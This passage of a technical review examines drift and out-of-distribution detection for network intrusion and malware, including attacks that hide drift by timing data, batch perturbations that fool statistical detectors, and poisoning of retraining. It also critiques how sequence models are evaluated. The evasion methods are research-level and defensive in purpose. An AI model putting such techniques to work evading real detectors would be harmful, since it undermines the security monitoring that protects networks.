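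Hinder and colleagues tried this on artificial streams of 1,000 items, using an MMD test and a recent window of 100 items. They recorded the smallest p-value in each stream over 500 runs. The table gives the value that this minimum exceeded in 90% of runs. Where it shows 0.00, the test detected the drift almost every time.

| Stream | Fixed reference of 100 | Fixed reference of 150 | Growing reference, from 100 | Sliding reference |
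|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic throughout | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Random for 100 items, then constant | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Random for 150 items, then periodic | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The attacker must know the windows' lengths and positions and control when each kind of data appears, but does not need access to the model or the metric. Controlling the timing is hard on a network, where most of the traffic belongs to other people.

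The equations also imply that an attacker must be present from the start to hide perfectly. If the first window contains nothing from one of the sources, later averages can match it only if that source never appears. A reference sample known to be clean therefore rules out perfect hiding, though a slow enough change may still go undetected by a test with limited data.

Hinder and colleagues suggest two other defenses. The first is to run several detectors with different windows, so that an attacker has to meet the conditions for evading all of them at once. The table shows that a longer reference window was enough to expose the periodic stream. The second is to use block-based tests, which look for any change inside a single window instead of comparing two averages. These tests are immune to window attacks.

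### Making a shifted batch look familiar

An attacker who can alter the inputs themselves does not need to control their timing. Kaya, Zafar and colleagues developed such an attack, partly at Amazon, and describe it in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* (2022). It alters a whole batch of images at once to minimise

γ · (sum over layers of the MMD between the altered batch and natural images) + (classification loss for the labels the attacker wants)

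using 200 steps of PGD. The first term makes the batch look natural in every layer of the network, and γ sets its weight. Matching only one layer was not enough, because a detector could still find the batch in another.

Given 30 images, a leading detector detected ordinary PGD every time. The new attack, with a budget of 0.03 (about 8 colour levels), made a CIFAR-10 classifier misclassify 97% of the images, and the same detector detected none of the batches of 100. Kaya and colleagues also tested a drift detector that had always detected a vchange from photographs of Boeing 737s to Boeing 747s. After the attack, it never detected the change, even with 300 images. The attack also works on detectors that judge one image at a time. With a budget of only 0.01, it raised the FPR95 of ReAct, a variant of the energy score, from 19% to 95% on pictures of house numbers.

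These results hold only when the attacker has full access to the network and controls every image in the batch. When the attacker had to work on a substitute network of the same design, only 46% of the images fooled the real one, and the best single-layer detector caught 84% of batches of 100 images. Larger batches also help the defender. With 2,000 altered images, half of them for tuning, the leading detector recognised the attack 78% of the time, but few defenders would have that many. Training the classifier adversarially reduced the attack's success to 42% at the same budget, and the detector then recognised 37% of the batches.

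### Evading a malware classifier and its drift detector

*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies an attacker with less access and a harder task. The defender has a classifier that labels programs as malicious or benign, and a drift detector that picks the 500 strangest new programs for a person to inspect. A malicious program gets through only if the classifier labels it benign and it is not among those 500.

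The attacker knows a random 10% of the training data and builds substitute models from it. The attacker computes a single change and applies it to every malicious program. The change must leave the programs working. In one of the two data sets, the attacker can alter only 17 of 2,381 features, and can only increase them, for example by adding unused space to a file.

Larger changes fooled the classifier more often when it was used alone. In that data set, with features rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the attack fooled the classifier for 77.7% of programs when changes were limited to 0.25, for 97.6% at a limit of 0.5, and for all of them at 0.75. CADE is a drift detector that measures how far a program's features lie from the centre of each known class. When the attack had to evade both CADE and the classifier, increasing the changes beyond a certain size made it less successful, because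 the larger changes produced feature values unlike anything in the training data.

A second detector, Transcendent, did not have this effect. It scores a program by its distance from the boundary between the two classes, so a program moved far onto the benign side looks like a typical benign program, however unusual it is. The Mahalanobis score and the logit-based scores differed similarly on images attacked with PGD.

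Attackers can also exploit retraining. The defender adds the strangest recent programs to the training data, with correct labels. The attacker can therefore submit harmless programs that contain the same change as the malware, so that the updated classifier learns to associate that change with benign software. With CADE, submitting more of these programs could again backfire. CADE's network has to reconstruct each program from a short summary. To keep many similar programs distinct, it moved them away from the benign centre, which made the attacker's malware look strange too.

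## How sequence models find anomalies in network traffic

Many network attacks consist of flows that look ordinary individually. A sequence model takes several flows in order as input, so it can in principle detect a pattern that spans them. Whether it does in practice depends partly on how the researcher groups the flows.

### From packets to windows

Monitoring software groups packets that share a five-tuple and arrive close together into a flow. The same two ports may communicate repeatedly and produce several flows with the same five-tuple. These flows, in time order, form a conversation, and a window is a fixed number of consecutive flows from a conversation. If a 20-flow window slides forward one flow at a time, a conversation of 22 flows gives three windows: flows 1–20, 2–21 and 3–22.

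Parlanti and Catania (2025), in *Temporal Analysis Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems*, give an example of a port scan with five flows, in which one computer contacts another on ports 22, 23, 21, 80 and 443 in turn. Any one of these could be a normal connection, but all five in a row suggest that someone is looking for a way in. In the traffic that *immUNITY* (2026) analyses, scan flows typically have one or two packets, while benign flows average between 46 and 98. But a single incomplete flow may just be a failed connection, so the study counts it as part of a scan only if the same source fails repeatedly.

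Password guessing also shows up only across several flows, and speed matters as well as order. Panopoulos, Bartsioka and colleagues (2026) point out in *A-THENA* that a Transformer usually encodes only the position of each item in a sequence, so password guesses 0.01 seconds apart get the same position codes as benign traffic 2 seconds apart. Across three data sets of attacks on connected devices, using packet timestamps instead raised accuracy by an average of 6.9 percentage points over the best order-only encoding.

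Grouping traffic by five-tuple can split a port scan or a series of password guesses across many conversations. Each probe in a port scan goes to a different port, so it has a different five-tuple. Each password guess does too if it opens a new connection from a new source port. Grouping by source address keeps the attack together but mixes it with that computer's other traffic. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a simpler option, which is to count how many different ports or addresses each source contacts in a fixed period.

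### Surprise at the next flow

One early way to score a sequence was to predict each flow from those before it. Radford, Apolonio and colleagues (2018), in *Network Traffic Anomaly Detection Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, treated flows as words in a sentence. They reduced each flow to a token made of its protocol and the logarithm of its size, rounded down. A TCP flow of 1,500 bytes became "TCP:10", because 1,500 lies between 2¹⁰ and 2¹¹. An LSTM read ten tokens and gave a probability for every possible eleventh. The anomaly score was the surprise

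−log p(actual next token | previous ten tokens)

which is 0.69 for a token with probability 0.5 and 6.9 for one with probability 0.001. They grouped the flows between each pair of addresses by hour and gave each hour the highest surprise in it.

In one study, researchers reported an AUROC of 0.84 on a week of simulated traffic with four kinds of attack. Their best model had trained on the whole data set, including the attacks it was later supposed to find. They acknowledge that this would not work in operation. Models trained only on the attack-free first day and a half did worse, possibly because they had much less data.

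Radford, Richardson and Davis (2018), in *Sequence Aggregation Rules for Anomaly Detection in Computer Network Traffic*, tried the method on CIC-IDS2017, this time training only on the benign first day. They kept the ten-token windows but scored every flow separately, and compared five ways of grouping flows, such as by source or by pair of addresses. They also tested a rule that ignored sequence and scored each token by its rarity in training. The table shows the AUROCs, giving the LSTM's as a range over the five groupings. The port token is the lower of a flow's two port numbers, with all ports above 10,000 merged.

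| Attack | Protocol and size: LSTM | Protocol and size: rarity | Port: LSTM | Port: rarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port scan | 0.23–0.63 | 0.96 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.98 |
| FTP password guessing | 0.46–0.73 | 0.64 | 0.79–0.89 | 0.91 |
| SSH password guessing | 0.47–0.60 | 0.51 | 0.65–0.84 | 0.87 |
| All attacks | 0.24–0.46 | 0.80 | 0.49–0.71 | 0.87 |

The rarity rule mostly matched or beat the LSTM. The LSTM did better mainly on two very rare attacks, infiltration and SQL injection, when the tokens were protocol and size.

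An AUROC of 0.24 means that the LSTM usually gave attack flows lower anomaly scores than other flows. Radford and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to predict more of whatever came before. The first password guess would then get a high score, but after ten identical guesses the model would predict the eleventh. They didn't test this explanation. If it is right, taking the highest score in each hour, as the earlier study did, would help, because the start of an attack would be enough to flag the whole hour.

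Predictability could itself be a warning sign. Shchur, Türkmen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Anomalous Event Sequences with Temporal Point Processes*, treat the problem explicitly as OOD detection and argue that likelihood is only one of many possible scores. They fit a model of how often events normally occur and use it to rescale time, so that normal events arrive at random with an average rate of one per unit. For a sequence that lasts V units and has gaps w_1, …, w_(N+1) around its N events, the score is

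ψ = (w_1² + … + w_(N+1)²) / V

For long normal sequences, ψ is close to 2. If V is 100 and events stop halfway, the empty half alone adds 50²/100 = 25. If events arrive exactly one third of a unit apart, ψ is 300 × (1/9)/100, or about 0.33. A two-sided test that compares ψ with the scores of training sequences can therefore flag both silence and a rapid, regular stream, such as automated password guesses.

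### Distance from normal sequences

Another early method turned each sequence into one vector and measured how far it was from normal ones. Nguyen, Tran and Le (2019), in *A Combination of Temporal Sequence Learning and Data Description for Anomaly-based NIDS*, ran an LSTM over a sequence of connection records and averaged its outputs into a vector h. Training on normal traffic only, they looked for the smallest sphere, with centre c and radius R, that contains most of the vectors:

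minimise R² + (1/(nν)) · Σ ξ_i, subject to ‖h_i − c‖² ≤ R² + ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0

Here n is the number of training sequences, ξ_i measures how far sequence i falls outside the sphere, and ν sets the penalty for such exceptions. A new sequence is normal if ‖h − c‖² ≤ R². This is an OOD detector in the usual form, with s(x) = −‖h − c‖² and τ = −R². Training adjusts the LSTM and the sphere together. Without further limits, the LSTM could send every sequence to the same point, which a sphere of radius zero would fit perfectly. Constraints on the LSTM's weights make that harder.

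The experiments used KDD99, a benchmark that was already two decades old. The table shows what share of each kind of traffic the detectors classified correctly, with an ordinary neural network for comparison.

| Network before the sphere | Normal | Denial of service | Probing | Remote break-in | Privilege escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 256 units | 88.5% | 97.0% | 99.8% | 29.6% | 92.0% |
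| LSTM, 5 steps | 92.9% | 97.0% | 97.5% | 80.0% | 11.0% |
| LSTM, 10 steps | 96.0% | 98.0% | 99.8% | 86.0% | 52.0% |

Using sequences greatly improved detection of remote break-ins, such as password guessing, but worsened detection of privilege escalation, where a single record may reveal the attack. It made no difference for probing, such as port scans. KDD99 records already contain counts of recent connections to the same computer, so one record includes some of the history. Rejecting 4% of normal sequences would cause 40,000 false alarms per million.

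Newer systems still train on benign traffic alone. *NetVAD* (2026) uses features from a large pre-trained traffic model. *Self-Supervised Learning of Graph Representations for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) shuffles the flows before dividing them into windows, so each window provides context but doesn't preserve the order of the flows.

*BLADE* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the 2019 method. It compresses each flow, assigns it to a cluster of similar flows, scores how badly the compression fits, and draws a one-class boundary around windows of 50 flows from one user. On traffic from the researchers' own test website, the average F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 0.973, falling to 0.535 without the cluster labels. The paper also reports an average of 0.980 on CIC-IDS2017, but three of the five rows behind that average match, to four decimal places, the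 rows for different attacks on the test website. The match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so the 0.980 is unreliable.

### Classifiers that learn from labelled attacks

Most sequence models for intrusion detection are supervised classifiers, not OOD detectors. They train on labelled attacks and assign a new kind of attack one of the labels from their training data. High accuracy on known attacks is therefore no evidence that they would detect an unknown one.

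*On the Evaluation of Sequential Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (Corsini, Yang and Apruzzese, 2021) compared an LSTM with a similar network that receives one flow at a time. On CIC-IDS2017, both had an F1 above 99.5%. On CTU13, a collection of real traffic mixed with botnet attacks, the LSTM reached 95.7% and the single-flow network 91.5%. The LSTM scored higher on CTU13 because it raised fewer false alarms, even though it missed more malicious flows (3.5% against 1.9%). It flagged about 0.9% of benign flows, compared with roughly 3% for the single-flow network, a rate inferred from the published F1.

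Some models described as temporal never receive a sequence. El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, find that most "temporal" convolutional networks slide over the features of one flow, or over short windows taken from one flow. Moczkodan and Ragab (2026), in *Do Transformers Actually Help Intrusion Detection?*, identify the same problem in two hybrid models with Transformer layers on CIC-IDS2017. The model by Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), which reached 91.1% accuracy, used inputs of effective length one. The model by Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), which reached 99.2%, reshaped every input to a sequence of length one before its LSTM and Transformer layers.

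Attention and LSTM layers can't use information about time when a sequence has only one item. Attention averages the items in a sequence using softmax weights, and the softmax of a single number is always 1, so the output is just a transformed copy of the input. An LSTM with one step has no earlier state to keep or discard. Such a model may be as accurate as reported, but its accuracy isn't evidence that sequences help.

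### Nine models on the same conversations

Moczkodan and Ragab rebuilt CIC-IDS2017 as a sequence task. They sorted 2.83 million flows by time, grouped them into conversations by five-tuple and cut the conversations into windows of 20 flows. Each flow had 76 numeric features, without addresses, ports or timestamps. Each window took the label of its last flow, as it would in a live system. They kept at most 50 windows per conversation so that long conversations would not dominate.

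Most conversations were very short. The procedure skips any conversation with a single flow, so the 1.46 million conversations produced only about 630,000 windows. It must therefore have dropped at least 830,000 conversations, including every scan probe that did not repeat its five-tuple. About 73% of the windows came from conversations with fewer than 20 flows and needed padding. Two attack classes had too few windows to use, which left benign traffic and 12 kinds of attack.

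Four of the nine models received only the last flow of each window: a linear support vector machine, a Random Forest (100 decision trees that vote), a plain neural network and a convolutional network that treats the features as a small picture. The other five, which received all 20 flows, were an LSTM, a GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM), a one-dimensional convolutional network and two Transformers, one with about 320,000 parameters and the other with about 70,000. The researchers ran each model with three random seeds.

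The main measure was macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all classes with equal weight. Accuracy is a poor measure here because 88.5% of the windows are benign, so a model that labels everything benign would be 88.5% accurate. The table gives the macro-F1 under four conditions. The grouped split keeps all windows from the same conversation together, in either the training data or the test data.

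| Model | Flows received | Random split, last flow repeated | Random split, padding masked | Unpadded windows only | Grouped split, padding masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Forest | 1 | 0.77 | – | – | 0.78 |
| Plain network | 1 | 0.51 | – | – | 0.52 |
| Support vector machine | 1 | 0.39 | – | – | 0.40 |
| Picture network | 1 | 0.34 | – | – | 0.41 |
| LSTM | 20 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
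| GRU | 20 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| 1D convolution | 20 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Transformer | 20 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Small Transformer | 20 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.38 |

On the usual random split, the best five models were within 0.022 of each other, which is too close to rank them with three seeds. The Random Forest scored 0.77 from a single flow, close to the LSTM's 0.78 from a sequence, so most of the information was in the single flow. The plain network scored 0.51 because it failed to use that information, so its gap to the LSTM doesn't show that sequences help a great deal.

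### Longer windows

Moczkodan and Ragab also varied the window length, with these macro-F1 scores:

| Model | 5 flows | 10 flows | 20 flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.664 | 0.740 | 0.778 |
| GRU | 0.651 | 0.720 | 0.766 |
| 1D convolution | 0.661 | 0.738 | 0.730 |
| Transformer | 0.571 | 0.674 | 0.745 |

Every model did better with windows of 20 flows than with windows of 5, although the convolutional network levelled off at 10. This is some of the best evidence in the study that sequences matter, but the longer windows also contained more padding, which repeated the last flow. Changing the window length also changes the test set, since a conversation of ten flows gives six windows of five but only one of 20. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of more real flows from the effects of padding and a different test set.

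### What the padding gives away

Repeating the last flow is the usual way to fill a short window. If a conversation has three flows, a, b and c, the window becomes a, b, c, c, c, with c repeated until it fills 18 positions. Real traffic hardly ever contains a run of flows that match in all 76 features. The model can also use the length of the run to infer how many flows the conversation had, which may help identify the type of attack.

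In the masked version, Moczkodan and Ragab filled the empty places with zeros and set the model to ignore them. The Transformer's macro-F1 fell from 0.78 to 0.53, while the LSTM's and GRU's fell by only about 0.02. They conclude that the Transformer had relied on the repetition.

Their conclusion is plausible, but the masked Transformer still received the last real flow. The Random Forest scored 0.77 from that flow, so a lack of information can't explain the Transformer's score of 0.53. Repetition may also have helped in a more legitimate way, by always putting the flow to be labelled in the last place. With masking, that flow can be anywhere from second to twentieth, and the Transformer has to learn to locate it. An LSTM that skips the masked places stops at the right flow. The researchers note that the masked version seems harder to train, and that their Transformer, unlike the LSTM, first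 turned each flow into a picture, which may have contributed to the problem.

Whichever explanation is right, the Transformer's original 0.78 depended on an arbitrary choice about how to fill empty places. A live system also can't avoid padding, because every conversation starts with fewer than 20 flows.

### Windows without padding

The Transformer had the best macro-F1 in the study, 0.89, on the 27% of windows that contained 20 real flows. All the other sequence models improved on these windows too. However, this subset has only nine of the 13 classes. Bot, Infiltration and both kinds of password guessing are missing because their conversations rarely have 20 flows.

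Much of the improvement comes from losing those classes. In the full test, the LSTM averaged 0.776 over 13 classes, for a total of 10.09. The four missing classes contributed at most 2.60 of this: 1.00 for each of the two kinds of password guessing, 0.56 for Bot and 0.04 for Infiltration, the last two being the best scores of any model. The other nine classes therefore averaged at least 7.49/9, or 0.83, so the absence of padding raised the LSTM's average by no more than about 0.02. The same calculation gives the Transformer a gain of at most 0.06, half of the apparent rise.

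The random split may have inflated even the Transformer's 0.89 on unpadded windows. A conversation shorter than 20 flows gives only one padded window, which can't appear in both the training and the test data. Longer conversations give overlapping unpadded windows, and neighbours share 19 of their 20 flows, so a test window can be nearly identical to a training window. Moczkodan and Ragab did not report results for unpadded windows under the grouped split, or for the Random Forest on unpadded windows. The 0.89 shows that a Transformer can do well on full windows, but not how much of this comes from the sequence.

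### New conversations and later traffic

The grouped split tests whether a model works on conversations that were not in its training data. This test also changed the padding, so the fair comparison for the sequence models is with the random split that used masked padding. The Transformer's average score went from 0.53 to 0.55, and the LSTM's from 0.76 to 0.75. But recall on the Bot class fell sharply for the LSTM, the GRU and the convolutional network, from 0.80 on the random split with repeated padding to 0.22 on the grouped split.

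False alarms changed much more than macro-F1. The Transformer wrongly flagged 0.04% of benign windows under the random split with repeated padding, and 2.7% under the grouped split with masking. Per million benign windows, that is an increase from 400 false alarms to 27,000. The Random Forest's rate fell slightly, from 0.16% to 0.14%. The Transformer's rate was therefore a quarter of the Random Forest's in the first test and about 19 times as high in the second. The study doesn't report a false-alarm rate for masking with a random split, so the Transformer's increase could come from the change in split or in padding, though the macro-F1 results suggest the padding.

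The researchers learned almost nothing from a chronological split, which used the first 80% of flows for training and the last 20% for testing. CIC-IDS2017 contains different attacks on different days, so only two of the 13 classes appeared in the test set. All nine models scored between 0.48 and 0.52. A model that calls everything benign would also score about 0.5, the average of an F1 close to 1 on benign traffic and 0 on the attack.

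### Why one flow goes so far

The Random Forest could detect port scans and password guessing from single flows because it trained on labelled attacks. An attack tool tends to produce thousands of nearly identical flows, and a classifier with labelled examples can learn what one of them looks like. Corsini and colleagues found the same for password guessing, where their single-flow network slightly beat the LSTM, with an F1 of 99.9% against 99.6% for FTP and 99.7% against 98.7% for SSH. An OOD detector has no labelled attacks to learn from, so it may depend more on context from other flows.

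The test was also poorly suited to showing what sequences can add. Grouping flows by five-tuple splits scans and logins across different sequences, and removing the timestamps prevents every model from using the time between flows. On CTU13, Corsini and colleagues kept flows from different conversations together in one sequence for each attack period, and the LSTM had a clear advantage. A stronger test would compare a sequence model with a Random Forest that is also given a few counts for each source, such as the number of ports contacted in the last minute.

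On CIC-IDS2017 as it stands, the case for a Transformer is weak. The Transformer took 1.73 milliseconds per window on a graphics card, compared with 0.13 for the LSTM, which had the same macro-F1 on the random split. The Random Forest took 0.27 milliseconds on an ordinary processor and trained in four seconds. Moczkodan and Ragab trained another Random Forest on individual flows rather than windows, which let it use all 15 classes. It scored 0.80, though on a different set of test examples.

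## Recognising attacks absent from training

A Random Forest trained on thousands of port scans can recognise another from a single flow, but that training may not help it recognise a new kind of attack. To simulate a new attack, researchers remove one type of attack from the training data and use it only for testing. They then check whether the classifier still labels that traffic as an attack and, if it doesn't, whether an OOD detector rejects it.

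### Combining six detectors

Corsini and Yang obtained an encouraging early result with a small neural network. They trained it on benign traffic and three kinds of attack from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the successor to CIC-IDS2017, and repeated this with two other sets of three attacks. They attached six post-hoc detectors. Four use MSP, ODIN, the Mahalanobis distance and the nearest-neighbour distance. The fifth, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the network several times with random units switched off and rejects a flow if its softmax scores vary too much. The sixth, the silhouette detector, rejects a flow that is not clearly closer to one class centre than to the others.

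Flows from attack types missing from training counted as OOD. Each detector used a threshold that rejected 5% of known validation traffic. The table shows the share of unseen attack flows in the 2018 data that each detector rejected with standard training.

| Detector | First training set | Second training set | Third training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 33.9% | 65.1% | 61.3% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 48.1% | 65.1% | 67.2% |
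| ODIN | 20.6% | 51.4% | 58.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 20.7% | 32.3% | 33.4% |
| Nearest neighbour | 83.9% | 59.5% | 64.8% |
| Silhouette | 9.5% | 25.4% | 17.9% |

No detector was reliable by itself, but the detectors failed on different attacks. With the first training set, the nearest-neighbour detector rejected 97% of botnet flows but only 1% of HTTP denial-of-service flows. The Mahalanobis detector rejected 0.1% of the botnet flows and all of the HTTP denial-of-service flows.

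Corsini and Yang therefore combined detectors, rejecting a flow if any one of them did. They ran all six on two versions of the network, one with an extra loss term that pulls each class towards its centre. Together, these 12 detectors rejected between 93.3% and 99.1% of unseen attack flows from the 2017 and 2018 data, but also up to 36% of benign validation flows. A combination of three detectors caught 92.3% to 96.7% of the attacks with about half as many false alarms. Combining detectors this way always adds false alarms. If 12 independent detectors each reject 5% of benign flows, together they reject 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

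The combinations caught nearly all the attacks from the 2017 network, but this is weak evidence that they can recognise attacks, because the detectors also rejected more than 70% of the benign traffic from that network. Much of what they detected was therefore the change of network. The totals exclude infiltration, in which an attacker works from inside a compromised computer. Corsini and Yang used it only to tune ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector, because neither the neural network nor the detectors recognised it well from the 20 features in use.

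Detailed labels helped in these tests. When Corsini and Yang merged the attacks in the first training set into a single "malicious" class, the share that MSP caught fell from 33.9% to 8.9%. With the labels still merged, adding the extra loss term raised the share to 54.1%.

### Single packets and a withheld attack

Matejek, Gehani and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE-NID*, got better results at a lower false-alarm rate. Their system classifies individual packets, so it doesn't have to wait for a flow to end. A small transformer reads the first 1,500 bytes of a packet's contents along with some header fields, and labels the packet benign or malicious. The OOD detector then estimates how common the transformer's internal features φ were among training packets with the same label. It uses a normalising flow (no relation to network flows), an invertible function g that turns the features into a vector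 with a standard Gaussian distribution. The estimated density is

log p(φ) = log n(g(φ)) + log |det J(φ)|

where n is the Gaussian density and J is the matrix of partial derivatives of g. The detector rejects packets with low density.

Matejek and colleagues removed one attack at a time from CIC-IDS2017. For the detector tests, they chose three attacks with many packets that a convolutional classifier recognised almost perfectly after training on them, but hardly at all otherwise. When the attack was withheld, the classifier's recall fell from 99.9% to 0.3% for FTP password guessing, from nearly 100% to 0.3% for SSH password guessing, and from 99.5% to 7.8% for infiltration. Packets from the withheld attack counted as OOD. The table gives the detector's results with the transformer, and MSP's for comparison.

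| Withheld attack | AUROC, SAFE-NID | Caught at 5% rejection, SAFE-NID | AUROC, MSP | Caught at 5% rejection, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTP password guessing | 0.994 | 100% | 0.403 | 0.2% |
| SSH password guessing | 0.990 | 100% | 0.192 | 0.2% |
| Infiltration | 0.967 | 77.9% | 0.317 | 3.4% |

The energy score did as badly as MSP. The Mahalanobis distance did nearly as well as the normalising flow, with AUROCs of 0.995, 0.982 and 0.955. With features from a plain neural network, the normalising flow's AUROC was only 0.864 to 0.912, so the choice of features mattered more than the method of modelling them. Matejek and colleagues report the best-performing layer for each network, which an operator could not identify without examples of the new attack.

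Port numbers may also explain the password-guessing results. The inputs include indicators for port 21, which FTP uses, and port 22, which SSH uses. The data contain 35,922 attack packets to or from port 21, exactly the number of FTP-guessing packets, and the counts for port 22 and SSH guessing also match, at 90,245. When either attack is withheld, the training data contain only benign packets on its port, which could explain why the classifier labelled the attack benign. Those packets make up only about 0.24% of benign traffic for port 21 and 0.86% for port 22, so a detector could reject everything on the port, catch the whole attack and stay well within its 5% allowance. Infiltration has no such shortcut, so the 77.9% result is more informative.

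The 5% allowance also means that most rejected packets are known traffic. The test data contained between 646 and 1,954 known packets for every packet of the withheld attack. Only one rejected packet in 33 belonged to the withheld attack for SSH guessing, one in 82 for FTP guessing and one in 126 for infiltration. Matejek and colleagues exclude attackers who know about the detector and try to evade it.

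### Unseen traffic from another data set

Higher scores are easier to get when the unfamiliar traffic comes from a different data set. *NetMamba+* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a traffic classifier that learns to fill in missing parts of unlabelled traffic, then trains on labelled examples. OOD detection used the entropy of the classifier's softmax output, which is low when one class dominates. The familiar traffic was CipherSpectrum, which contains encrypted traffic from 41 applications. Four other data sets supplied the unfamiliar applications, attacks, VPN traffic and malware.

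| Unfamiliar traffic | Share of its flows that are encrypted | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 100% | 0.9455 | 36.7% |
| Attacks | 0.2% | 0.9825 | 4.6% |
| VPN | 6.7% | 0.9720 | 7.2% |
| Malware | 5.3% | 0.9668 | 10.7% |

When the detector rejects 5% of known flows, it catches 95.4% of flows from the attack data but only 63.3% of flows from unknown applications. An earlier version of the model that used only raw bytes had a lower AUROC on unknown applications (0.8817) but a better FPR95 (27.4%), so which version is better depends on the measure.

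The encryption figures suggest that the detector may have relied on whether flows were encrypted. Every flow in CipherSpectrum is encrypted, and the detector did worst on the one unfamiliar set that is also fully encrypted. Rejecting every unencrypted flow would give an AUROC of about 0.999 on the attack data, better than the model's 0.9825. The malware set also includes traffic from benign applications, all of which counted as OOD. These results therefore measure how well the model recognises a different collection of traffic. An operator needs to find a new attack within their own traffic, where the benign flows come from the same computers. Wang and colleagues also did not report which data they used to choose the entropy score's temperature for these tests.

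### Altered attacks and missing families

Some researchers create artificial new attacks by altering known ones. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, originally planned to do this and withheld some real attacks only to check that the artificial ones were a fair substitute. The artificial attacks were not a fair substitute, and this mismatch became the subject of the study.

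Zaro used a corrected release of CIC-IDS2017 and removed 384,746 exact duplicates and 28 flows whose features appeared under two labels. This left about 1.7 million flows with 82 features each. Zaro grouped the attacks into six families, leaving out infiltration and Heartbleed because they had only 36 and 11 flows. The four models were a Random Forest, XGBoost (which adds decision trees one at a time to correct earlier errors), a one-dimensional convolutional network and FT-Transformer (which treats each feature as a token). All were ordinary classifiers with two classes, benign and attack. Zaro set each threshold so that the model flagged 1% of benign validation flows, and ran everything with five random seeds.

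In the perturbation test, an attacker alters flows from known attacks to make them look benign. The attacker can change 42 features that depend on what the attacking computer sends and when, such as packet sizes, counts and timings. The server's replies and the TCP flags stay fixed. The budget ε applies to features on a standardised logarithmic scale. In the original units, a change of ε multiplies 1 + |x| by exp(εσ), where x is the feature's value and σ is its standard deviation on the logarithmic scale. For the median feature, ε = 0.2 gives a factor of 1.9, so a count of 9 packets could rise to about 10 × 1.9 − 1 = 18.

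Zaro attacked the neural models with PGD and all four models with a search that changes one feature at a time and keeps any change that lowers the attack score. Another search, used only on the tree models, tried values on either side of their split thresholds. The robustness figure in the next table is the lowest detection rate under any of the attacks with ε up to 0.2. The rows below it come from retraining each model without one family and then testing it on that family.

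| Attack flows detected at a 1% false-alarm rate | Random Forest | XGBoost | 1D convolution | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks, unaltered | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Known attacks, worst perturbation | 99.7% | 99.7% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| Unseen denial of service (DoS) | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Unseen distributed denial of service (DDoS) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
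| Unseen port scans | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Unseen password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Unseen botnet | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
| Unseen web attacks | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| **Mean of the six unseen families** | **76.2%** | **40.2%** | **25.8%** | **22.8%** |

For every model with every seed, the robustness figure was higher than the percentage of new attacks caught, by 24 to 72 percentage points. It ranked both tree models above both neural ones but couldn't distinguish XGBoost from the Random Forest, even though the Random Forest caught almost twice as many flows from unseen families.

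Zaro also tested the tree models with an exact solver that either finds a successful perturbation or proves that none exists within the allowed region. At ε = 0.2, it proved that at least 99.8% of the sampled flows were safe with the Random Forest, and nearly all of them with XGBoost, so a weak attack can't explain the gap for these models. The neural models have no such proof. At ε = 0.5, where the median feature can change by a factor of five, detection fell to 18.7% for the convolutional network and 66.7% for FT-Transformer.

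The averages also hide large differences between seeds. The Random Forest caught more than 80% of unseen port scans with two seeds and less than 26% with the other three. FT-Transformer caught 88.2% of botnet flows with one seed and none with the other four. The botnet and web-attack results come from only 221 and 32 test flows per seed, so Zaro draws no conclusions about those families individually. Across the four larger families alone, the gap between robustness and detection was still 24 to 66 points.

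### Why robustness does not carry over to new attacks

A perturbed flow starts as a known attack and stays close to it. In Zaro's test, 40 of the flow's 82 features are left unchanged, and the others can change only within the perturbation budget. A new attack family can differ from known attacks in every feature and by any amount.

Suppose a detector uses one feature, on which benign flows score between 0 and 4 and known attacks between 8 and 10, and flags anything above 6. An attacker who can shift a flow's score by 1 can't get a known attack below 7, so the detector still catches it. But a new, slower attack that scores 3 goes undetected. The wide margin around the known attacks makes the detector robust to altered versions of them, but doesn't help it detect a new attack that scores like benign traffic.

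Some of Zaro's other results fit this explanation. Zaro mixed the features of two known families to create hybrid flows, which lie between attacks the models had trained on. The models caught between 70.6% and 94.8% of these flows, a far higher share than for most unseen families. Every model also caught unseen DDoS, which resembles the DoS attacks still in the training data.

But the resemblance helped the neural models in only one direction. After training on DDoS but not DoS, they caught about 4% of DoS flows, while both tree models caught nearly 98% or more. How close a new attack is to a known one therefore depends on which features the model has learned to use. Zaro didn't measure distances between families, so the explanation is plausible but untested. It's also unclear why the tree models were so robust, though Zaro suggests that many of their splits use features the attacker can't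 change.

### Later traffic, a second data set and other detectors

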